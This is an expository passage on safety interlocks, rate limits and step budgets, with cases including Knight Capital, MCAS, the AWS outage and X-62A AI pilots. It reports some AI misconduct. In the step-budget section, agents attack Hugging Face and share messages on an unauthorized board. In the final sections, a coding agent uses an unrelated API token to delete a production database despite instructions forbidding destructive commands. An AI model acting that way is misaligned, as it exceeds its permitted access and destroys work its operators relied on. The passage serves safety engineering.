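In *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, Lundteigen and Rausand apply the same reasoning to downtime. A single channel that fails at a random moment stays out of action for half the test interval on average.

Suppose *λ* is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 57 years. With yearly tests (every 8,760 hours), the probability of failure on demand is 0.0088, about one failure in 114 demands. Testing the same equipment every five years instead raises the probability to 0.044, or one in 23.

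A second channel, with its own sensor, logic and valve, can stop the flow if the first one fails. If the two failed independently, the chance that both were out of action at time *t* would be (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)² ÷ 3 over the interval between tests. With yearly tests, the average would be 0.0001, about 85 times lower than for one channel.

Real channels are rarely that independent. The same technician may miscalibrate both sensors, or the same sludge may block both. Suppose that a fraction *β* = 5% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures. Then

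probability of failure on demand = ((1 − *β*)*λT*)² ÷ 3 + *βλT* ÷ 2 = 0.00009 + 0.00044 = 0.00053.

The common-cause term accounts for 83% of the total, although it comes from only 5% of the failures. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives formulas that also allow for repair time and for faults that automatic diagnostics find. Without those additions, the formulas reduce to the expression above.

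A third identical channel would therefore add little protection. It would nearly eliminate the first term but leave the second, so the total would fall only from 0.00053 to 0.00044. Reducing the common-cause share from 5% to 2% would lower the total for two channels to 0.00027. Engineers can reduce the share by choosing sensors of different types, mounting them in different places and having different people calibrate them. The 5% is a judgement, and SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a Norwegian research report, covers several methods for estimating the share in a particular plant. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand sets a stricter standard for whole layers of protection, which count as independent only if somebody demonstrates that they have no potential for common-cause failure.

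IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 covers 0.0001 down to 0.00001.

| Interlock | Test interval | Average probability of failure on demand | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5 years | 0.044 | SIL 1 |
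| One channel | 1 year | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| Two channels, 5% common cause | 5 years | 0.0045 | SIL 2 |
| Two channels, 5% common cause | 1 year | 0.00053 | SIL 3 |

To claim a level, a system needs a good number and must also meet the standard's requirements for the design process and for how many faults the hardware must tolerate.

These bands apply only to interlocks that face a demand no more than once a year. For more frequent demands, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. By that measure, a single channel with *λ* = 2 × 10⁻⁶ reaches only SIL 1, even with yearly tests.

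A second channel that can stop the flow on its own also adds a second source of spurious trips. Requiring both channels to agree prevents most of these trips but raises the probability of failure on demand to 0.018, twice that of a single channel, because a failure in either channel can then block the trip. Many plants compromise by using three channels and tripping when any two agree, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. In this example, that arrangement gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.00072, still within SIL 3.

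### AI pilots inside safety trips

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight-control software. In December 2022, AI agents controlled it on 12 flights over California, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The agents manoeuvred against simulated opponents with a human safety pilot on board.

The agents flew with automatic safety trips that were more than two decades older than they were. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that the system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controls, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. The Air Force installed new computers for the AI work in 2022 but left the trips unchanged. *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a brochure from Calspan, which supported the aircraft, describes the automatic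 monitor as fourfold redundant.

The X-62A is still in danger immediately after a trip. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things "still look like they're going bad" at first and then slowly improve. The limits have to leave room for that recovery, just as the tank's level switch has to sit below the rim.

The main benefit was that engineers could fly software they had not fully checked. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could test an agent, update it with flight data and fly the new version within hours. Calspan had similarly said in 2005 that users could change the experimental software without extensive verification because it was not critical to flight safety. James Valpiani, who headed the school, said in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that even very immature software never really puts the aircraft or crew at risk.

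That confidence fits the design, but the published flight results alone can't justify it. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency that ran part of the programme, reported no major issues in the first flights, though the aircraft behaved somewhat differently than in simulations. In 2023 the programme moved on to dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force announcement (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights and says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

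The safety pilots never used their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights, according to Kohler, but the announcement gives no count of automatic trips. The agents may have stayed well inside the limits, or the trips may have stopped them repeatedly. Either is compatible with a safe flight, so the absence of pilot interventions does not show how well the agents stayed within the limits on their own. Officials also withheld the AI's win-loss record, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the agents pushed the aircraft to win.

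Twenty-one flights are too few to establish a low accident rate. Even if one flight in ten ended in a crash, there would be about an 11% chance of completing 21 flights without one. The case for safety rests mainly on the separate, redundant monitor and its long record with other experimental software.

Trips also allow a lot of strange behaviour within the limits. In 2025 the school flew about half a dozen flights with AI agents trained to evade missiles. Aerospace America reported that the crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the school tested additional rules that keep an agent within operational limits chosen by the user. Such rules can restrict behaviour that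 the aircraft could survive.

### When an interlock blocks the needed action

The main objection to interlocks is that they can block an action somebody urgently needs. The landing of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on September 14, 1993 is a well-documented example.

An airliner slows down on the runway using wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the ground, and reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. Aircraft designers therefore use a permissive that keeps the spoilers and reversers locked until the aircraft is on the ground.

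The Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw used its main landing gear to determine whether it was on the ground. The reversers could deploy only when both main shock absorbers were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers could deploy under the same condition or when wheel speed was above 72 knots on both sides. The crew could not override either lock.

The crew had received a warning of sudden wind changes and approached about 20 knots faster than normal, in heavy rain. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind, but the wind had shifted and much of it was now behind them. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked until the left shock absorber compressed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels turning fast enough, took effect about four seconds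 after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. One pilot and one of the 64 passengers died.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that much of the online debate about such accidents lacked the numbers needed to tell whether an effect mattered. Flight data show that the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots between the left wheels' touchdown and the end of the runway, an average deceleration of about 1.9 m/s². Had the same deceleration begun at first contact, at 170 knots, the aircraft would have needed about 2,000 metres to stop, and 2,030 metres of runway remained. The delay may therefore have caused the overrun. This estimate is rough, because braking might have been weaker with one main leg in the air.

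The investigators nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. They wrote that the crew could still have abandoned the landing and flown another approach, and they treated the locked braking devices as a contributing factor. Both findings can be true, since pilots make mistakes on approach and the interlock made this one worse by blocking the equipment that could have corrected it.

Its designers had used compressed shock absorbers as a sign that the plane was on the ground, and that sign failed in a banked landing. The wheel-speed condition, an apparent second way to release the spoilers, also required both sets of wheels to be firmly on the runway. A single cause therefore defeated both conditions, just as one shared fault can disable two safety channels.

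Requiring a signal from both legs, like requiring two sensors to agree, means that one faulty sensor cannot release the reversers in flight, but one missing signal can keep them locked on the ground. Designers could accept a lighter load, or one compressed leg together with a height reading near zero, but either change would make a wrong release somewhat more likely. It was reasonable to favour blocking, since a reverser that deploys in flight can kill everybody on board and a short delay is harmless on most landings. But that argument depends on the delay being short, and the A320's logic set no upper limit on it.

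### Systems without a simple safe state

At Warsaw, withholding the braking devices was safe while the aircraft was in the air but dangerous once it had landed. For some machines, such as an aircraft in flight or a walking robot, cutting the power is never reliably safe.

A falling robot can do serious harm. If a 60 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules. In the earlier example of a robot arm striking a free hand at the highest permitted speed, the flesh absorbed about half a joule. Only part of the falling robot's energy would go into a person it fell on, but even 1% would be about nine times what the hand absorbed.

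One solution is to stop the machine under power and then switch it off. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines this as a category 1 stop and immediate removal of power as a category 0 stop. A robot arm can also have spring-loaded brakes that hold its joints when the power fails. But a two-legged robot keeps its balance by moving and can topple even with every joint locked, so it has to crouch or sit down before the power goes off.

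A controlled crouch protects well against a bad decision by the robot's AI model, provided that a separate, simpler controller takes over. It protects less well against a broken knee motor or an empty battery, because the robot needs working knees and power to crouch. The crouch's probability of failure on demand therefore has to account for the motors, the balance sensors and the reserve power, whereas the tank interlock depended on little more than a spring.

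Aircraft designers use a similar approach, with a manoeuvre in place of the crouch. Fighter jets with automatic ground-collision avoidance roll level and pull up when the computer predicts an impact. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, argue that abrupt takeovers of this kind can be too conservative for aircraft that need to operate close to their limits. Their alternative phases the backup manoeuvre in gradually:

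command to the aircraft = (1 − *w*) × pilot's command + *w* × backup command.

The weight *w* depends on a margin *h*. Many times a second, a computer predicts the path that would result if the backup manoeuvre began immediately, and *h* is the smallest distance between that path and any limit. The weight is *w* = e<sup>−*kh*</sup>, where *k* sets how early the backup begins to take over. With *k* = 0.01 per foot, the backup has a 1% share of control at a margin of 460 feet, 37% at 100 feet and full control at zero.

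The prediction matters because an aircraft can be inside its permitted area and already unable to stay there. The backup manoeuvre in these tests was a level U-turn. A jet flying at 200 m/s and banked at 60 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of 2.4 km. If it is heading straight at a boundary 1 km away, it will cross the boundary even if it starts the turn immediately. The margin *h* is already negative, but an interlock that checked only the jet's current position would not detect a problem.

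Singletary and colleagues tested the method on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024 and report success on all 14 test points. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-load, the acceleration that the crew feel. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and dive through the floor. In the g-load test, the command stayed within the set range of 0.2 to 4 g, but the measured load overshot it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded with a delay. The limit therefore has to be set somewhat short of the dangerous load.

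The mathematical guarantee also depends on the model used for the prediction, which treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. In the U-turn example, a 20 m/s wind towards the boundary would push the jet roughly 370 metres further during the first quarter of the turn, so operators would need to add that distance to the margin. An AI agent might also find weaknesses that a human pilot did not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related safety filter with a neural network as the pilot, but only in simulation.

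For a walking robot, the equivalent rule would allow only steps from which it can still crouch safely. That is hard to guarantee on a slippery floor or after a push, when the robot may have a fraction of a second to react. Designers can instead accept that it will sometimes fall and protect people from the fall. A robot 1.7 metres tall can reach roughly that far when it topples, or further with its arms out, so a permissive could allow it to walk only while sensors detect nobody within, say, 2.5 metres. If somebody steps inside that distance, the robot has to crouch under power, because a trip that cut the power would make it fall.

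## Rate limits and running totals

A small harmful action can do as much damage as a large one if a system keeps repeating it. Suppose a program can pay out at most $500 at a time. A fault that sends a $500 payment 1,000 times costs $500,000. An interlock that checks each payment separately would approve all of them, because none exceeds the cap.

Rate limits and cumulative caps, such as the morphine pump's lockout and four-hour maximum, restrict repeated actions. Unlike a cap on a single action, both depend on a record of earlier actions. They fail if that record is wrong or never reaches the device that enforces the limit.

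### The token bucket

Many online services limit rates with an algorithm called the token bucket. The bucket is a counter, and each token in it permits one action:

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens.
2. It gains *r* tokens a minute but never holds more than *b*.
3. When the controller requests an action, the limiter removes one token and lets the action through.
4. If less than one token remains, the limiter refuses the action or makes it wait.

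With *b* = 3 and *r* = 1, a program that suddenly requests ten payments gets three at once and then one a minute. After three minutes without requests, the bucket is full again. The program can therefore handle a short burst of legitimate work, which a fixed gap between payments would delay.

Suppose that a fault begins and somebody stops the system *T* minutes later. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens when the fault begins and gains at most *rT* before the stop. Each action uses one token, so there can be at most *b* + *rT* actions. If each has an effect of at most *c*, then

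total effect ≤ *c*(*b* + *rT*).

The morphine pump's lockout works like a bucket that holds one token and takes six minutes to refill. Over four hours, it allows at most 1 + 40 = 41 doses of 1 mg. This is 1 mg more than the 40 mg calculated earlier because it includes a dose at the end of the fourth hour.

For the payment program, let the bucket hold 10 tokens and gain one a minute. The most that a fault can cost depends heavily on how soon somebody notices it:

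| Time until somebody stops the program | Cap of $500 per payment | Cap of $100 per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 hour | $35,000 | $7,000 |
| 12 hours (overnight) | $365,000 | $73,000 |
| 60 hours (a weekend) | $1,805,000 | $361,000 |

A low cap can still allow large losses if nobody detects the fault quickly. A fault that runs overnight under the $100 cap can cost seven times as much as one that somebody stops within 10 minutes under the $500 cap. The size of the bucket matters mainly at the start, because it accounts for half of the payments in the first 10 minutes but only 10 of the 730 overnight.

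A cumulative cap can remove the dependence on *T*. If the program stops after paying out $20,000, which would take half an hour, and stays stopped until a person restarts it, an unattended weekend costs at most $20,000. If the cap instead resets every midnight, a fault that runs from Friday evening to Monday morning spans four calendar days and can cost $80,000.

The bound is also tighter if the tokens stand for dollars instead of payments. Most payments are much smaller than the largest legitimate one, but a limit on the number of payments lets every payment be that large. Suppose the program normally pays out $50 a minute. A bucket that holds $5,000 and gains $100 a minute allows twice the normal spending, but it limits the overnight loss to $77,000, compared with $365,000 when each token permits a payment of up to $500.

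All of this assumes a single bucket. If the program runs on eight servers and each has its own full-sized bucket, the bound is eight times as high.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its systems made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a running total had stopped working seven years before these trades.

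The system, called SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to stock exchanges to fill it. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete.

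In July 2012 Knight added code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth, the flag still started Power Peg.

When the market opened, seven servers processed their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for each parent order, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

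Knight's trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each, and lost an average of about $115 per trade. A cap on the size of a single trade could hardly have caught them. Citigroup's 2022 trading error began with one oversized entry, but Knight's loss came from many small trades, made at a rate of nearly 1,500 a second and totaling about 19,000 for each customer order. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

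Knight did have limits. One kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as these 212 had. Another capped the position at $2 million in the account where the unmatched trades ended up, but Knight had not connected that limit to order entry, so SMARS kept trading after the account passed it.

By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Together these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed the limit within the first second. At the same ratio of loss to position, stopping there would have limited the loss to about $140,000, plus any losses on orders already on their way to the exchanges. Knight's position limits counted only completed trades,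 so they would not have included those orders.

The limit also has to apply to the gross position, which is the sum of purchases and short sales. Knight's gross position was $6.65 billion, but its net position was only $350 million, so a limit based on the net position would have badly understated the problem. Knight correctly set its $2 million limit on the gross position.

In practice, stopping the system depended on people. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

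Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so SMARS kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, and the trading got worse. In the token bucket's terms, removing the code raised *r*, and the search extended *T*.

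The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave SMARS with those that enter it. If the router can never trade more shares than customers have ordered, the 212 small orders limit its total trading no matter how long the fault lasts. The comparison would have to count both completed trades and orders still waiting at an exchange, because a router may need to cancel an order and send it elsewhere.

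Knight already used automatic stops elsewhere. Some of one trading group's strategies shut down when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. In October 2011, another desk mistakenly traded on test data left over from a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices after a single trade, equivalent to a token bucket with one token and no refill. It did not ask whether its other systems needed a similar limit.

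A false alarm from an automatic stop on SMARS would have held up many customers' orders, since the router handled 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares. But even monthly false alarms would probably have cost less than one morning without the stop. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to the markets. The rule requires automatic controls on individual orders, orders over a short period and the firm's total exposure.

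### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The system at Knight repeated its action on its own, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots' attempts to correct an error allowed the software to repeat it.

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an airliner's tail, and tilting it raises or lowers the nose. Pilots adjust it with electric trim switches. For quicker corrections, they pull or push the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabilizer's rear edge. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. MCAS read this angle from a single sensor.

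Each MCAS activation moved the stabilizer by a bounded amount, but the software did not account for the stabilizer's current position. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, FAA (2020), explains that MCAS reset whenever a pilot used the trim switches and then released them, even for a very short correction. If the sensor still indicated a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, so the movements added up.

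Let each activation move the stabilizer by *u*, and let the pilot undo *p* of that before releasing the switch. After *n* rounds the stabilizer is off by

*n*(*u* − *p*).

A pilot who reverses 80% of each MCAS activation is left with an error equal to one full activation after five rounds and two after ten. The elevator can compensate for some of this error, but it eventually reaches the end of its travel. A faulty reading from one sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157.

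Boeing had enlarged the movement during development. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, senior programme managers approved a redesign of MCAS on March 30, 2016. That year, Boeing staff questioned whether pilots could counteract repeated activations, but the company did not investigate their concerns thoroughly enough. The chief project engineer who approved the design did not know that MCAS could activate repeatedly.

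Pilots also needed more time to respond than Boeing assumed. CBS News reported that the company had counted on a response in about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a 2012 simulator test and judged the result "catastrophic". Hours after managers approved the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The redesign had already increased *c*, and this decision probably increased *T* as well, because pilots who have never heard of a system are likely to take longer to recognize its faults.

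The corrected software compares two sensors and does not use them for MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also allows MCAS to activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. Using the trim switches no longer resets MCAS, which can activate again only after the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack.

Boeing also added a limit based on the stabilizer's position. Once the stabilizer passes a reference point, MCAS can't move it further, which leaves the pilots enough elevator travel to control the aircraft. This limit works as a cumulative cap without a counter because the stabilizer's position already reflects every earlier movement. It would still hold if a faulty signal kept swinging between high and low and the software treated each swing as a new event.

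The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. A cap on position meets that requirement because it does not grow with elapsed time *T*, as the bound for a token bucket does.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A rate limit always allows at least one action, so it gives no protection when the first action does all the damage. The outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, on October 19 and 20, 2025, began with such an action. Later the same night, another automatic system made the outage worse by removing working equipment too quickly.

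AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the start of the disruption to the directory that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. One program regularly wrote new plans for the directory, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, applied them. Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use.

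One copy ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional entry, its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer plan with a much older one. Meanwhile another copy had finished applying the latest plan and started a clean-up of very old plans, which deleted the one the slow copy had just put into use. Deleting that plan removed every address for the regional entry at once and left the system in a state that no copy could repair. Engineers restored the directory by hand 2 hours and 37 minutes later.

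Limiting the clean-up to one deletion an hour would not have prevented this. The clean-up needed a check on each deletion, such as one that blocked it if the plan was still in use or if it would leave an entry empty. AWS switched off the two programs worldwide and said it would correct the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans before turning the programs back on.

The damage then spread to services that relied on DynamoDB. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and its attempts to reconnect timed out before they could finish. New attempts joined the queue and made the overload worse. Engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. it had regained contact with all the servers.

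New virtual machines started before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks marked them as faulty even when they worked. Load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, took these machines out of service and put them back when the next check succeeded. The changing results overloaded the health-check system, which then triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and disabled the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which returned the healthy equipment to service.

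AWS said it was adding a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. A limit like this gives engineers more time to respond. Suppose a service has 12 machines and needs eight. If faulty checks remove one machine a minute, the service falls short after the fifth removal, within about five minutes. With a token bucket that permits two removals at once and one more each hour, the fifth removal happens after three hours. AWS's engineers took 2 hours and 44 minutes to stop the false removals after detecting them.

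The drawback is that machines that really have failed stay in service longer and receive some customers' requests. A limit on each load balancer also doesn't cap the total across the region.

Rate limits also slowed the recovery for customers. While AWS restricted requests for new virtual machines, many failed with a "request limit exceeded" error. Engineers began relaxing the restrictions at 11:23 a.m. and finished by 1:50 p.m. AWS plans to tie one of its limits to the length of the queue, so that the system accepts less work when it is behind.

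### Step budgets for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands or visiting websites. When even one occurrence of a harm would be too many, such as a break-in to another company's computers, operators can limit how many attempts the agent gets. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), a single-author preprint, derives the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance of a bad event below a chosen tolerance.

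In the model, an attempt can end the run in four ways, each with its own probability:

- *s*, the agent completes the task within its permitted scope
- *g*, the agent stops safely, for example by reporting that the task is impossible
- *d*, an outside monitor stops it
- *e*, the agent causes an effect outside its permitted scope, which Bouke calls an escape

The probabilities add up to *h*, the chance that a given attempt ends the run. For an escape to happen on attempt *t*, the run must first survive *t* − 1 attempts, so the probability is *e*(1 − *h*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. Adding this up over a budget of *K* attempts gives

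chance of an escape = (*e* ÷ *h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*K*</sup>).

If *ε* is the highest acceptable chance, solving for *K* gives

largest budget = ln(1 − *εh* ÷ *e*) ÷ ln(1 − *h*), rounded down.

When *ε* is at least *e* ÷ *h*, no budget is too large, because the run is likely enough to end in some other way first.

If an agent with no safe stopping and no monitor has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of an escape on each attempt, the formula gives 5.2 attempts for a tolerance of 5%. The agent therefore gets five attempts. The chance of an escape is then 4.8%, and a sixth attempt would raise it to 5.7%.

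The chance of finishing the task in five attempts is also only 4.8%. In this model the ratio of completed tasks to escapes is always *s* ÷ *e*, whatever the budget, so a smaller budget reduces escapes and completed tasks in the same proportion. Improving the ratio requires a lower *e*, for instance by isolating the agent more strictly from the internet. Halving *e* to 0.5% doubles the budget to 10 attempts and gives the agent about a 9% chance of finishing.

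The calculation assumes that the probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next and do not depend on the budget. Neither assumption is safe, because an agent that can track its remaining attempts may behave differently with two left than with 50.

The risk also varies between tasks. Bouke uses figures from OpenAI's report on a 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shared messages on an unauthorized board. Tasks that no model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as tasks that some model had solved. That ratio measures discussion of tasks, not break-ins, but it suggests that impossible tasks carry more risk. An agent is also most likely to use its whole budget on impossible tasks, so a limit based on the average task will be too generous for them.

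Operators rarely have good values to put into the formula. None of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke audited had published everything needed to estimate the probabilities, and 79 did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from other failures. The evaluations also counted attempts in 17 different units, so a budget of five can mean five tool calls in one evaluation and five minutes of running time in another.

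The risk rises quickly with the number of agents. If 20 independent agents each have a 4.8% chance of an escape, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, an operator has to set a far lower tolerance for each agent. With the probabilities in this example, the overall chance would exceed 5% even if each agent made only one attempt.

A crude budget is still useful because it works even when the agent cannot stop itself. In one incident that Bouke lists, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a test, but a misconfiguration made the abort command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. A step limit in the software around the agent would have ended the run without that command.

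### Spending limits for AI agents

A step budget doesn't limit how much an agent can spend in one step, so an agent that buys things also needs spending limits. Payment schemes for agents can provide a virtual card or a restricted payment token instead of the owner's full card details. Depending on the scheme, the owner can set a maximum for each purchase, a maximum total, an expiry date and a list of permitted sellers. The payment company declines anything outside those limits, so the agent cannot exceed them unless it can also access the account where the owner sets them.

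Suppose the owner limits an agent's card to $50 per purchase and $200 a day. A faulty agent that keeps reordering the same $50 item can buy four before the card is declined. If the daily total resets at midnight, it can buy four just before midnight and four just after, spending $400 within minutes. Limiting spending over any 24-hour period prevents this but still allows $6,000 over 30 days if nobody notices. For a single errand, the owner can instead set a $200 limit that does not renew.

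The total should include a purchase as soon as the payment company approves it. Sellers often reserve the money when a customer orders and collect it only when they ship the goods, which can be days later. If the total counted only collected payments, the agent could place many more orders before the total rose. Knight's position limits similarly left out orders that were still waiting at an exchange.

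A prepaid balance is simpler, if the account cannot be overdrawn. An agent with $200 in its account can lose at most $200, however long the owner takes to notice. Automatic top-ups remove that protection. If $50 is added whenever the balance falls below $50, the top-ups work like the refill in a token bucket, except that they are triggered by the agent's spending rather than by time. A faulty agent can then keep spending as fast as the payment system allows, until the account that funds the top-ups is empty.

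## Delays, second approvals and staged release

Deleting a database does all its damage in one step, so operators cannot contain it with a rate limit or with a cap on size, such as a spending limit. For actions like this, they can put limits on the procedure. A delay keeps the action reversible for a set time, and a second approval blocks it until another person or device agrees. Staged release applies a change to a small share of targets first, which limits how many a bad change can reach before somebody notices. A closed list of permitted actions limits the kinds of action the controller can take.

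A 48-hour wait before deletion is a hard limit on the customer's software if the hosting company's servers enforce it on every route to deletion.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database that PocketOS's customers relied on.

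The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a login credential that did not match. It searched for another way in and found an API token, a string of characters that lets software act on an account, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway one command, which deleted the volume (a virtual disk) holding the production data. All of this took nine seconds and happened despite written instructions not to run destructive commands.

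Railway already had a limit that could have saved the data. When a customer deleted a volume through the web dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours and let them undo the deletion. The agent used the API, the interface for programs, where the same deletion took effect immediately.

Railway staff knew about the difference. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same API and asked whether anyone could recover it. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* also warned that the command was permanent. A warning in the documentation helps a person who reads it first, but it doesn't delay or block the command.

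A narrower token would also have blocked the deletion. Crane's company had created this one to add and remove web domains, and he writes that the page where they created it had no warning that it could also delete volumes. He says every Railway token had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the page did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

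A token restricted to the staging environment could not have accessed the production volume. But such restrictions limit where a token works, not which actions it can perform, and Crane needed one that could only change domains.

### Conflicting accounts of the backups

Crane wrote that the deletion also destroyed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway's documentation listed, among the known limitations, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old, and Crane spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

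The data could be recovered. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the API's deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane confirmed the recovery.

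The early reports of permanent loss were wrong, though Crane accurately described what he could see at the time. A backup that the customer cannot find and support staff don't offer is a weak safeguard. The employee who answered antjanlaban did not mention disaster backups. Either those backups did not cover that volume or Railway did not normally restore them for a customer's own mistake, and the public accounts don't show which.

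### How the 48-hour delay works

An earlier article, Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the dashboard's procedure:

1. The server checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor login, asks for the second factor.
2. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to run out.
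5. It then restores the volume or destroys it.

If something goes wrong during the wait, the program clears the deletion time and reports the failure, so the data stays, as it should. But the function that starts the procedure deletes the volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay, or if the user or the record of the change is missing. A safer version would delay every deletion unless somebody with special authority explicitly asked for an immediate one.

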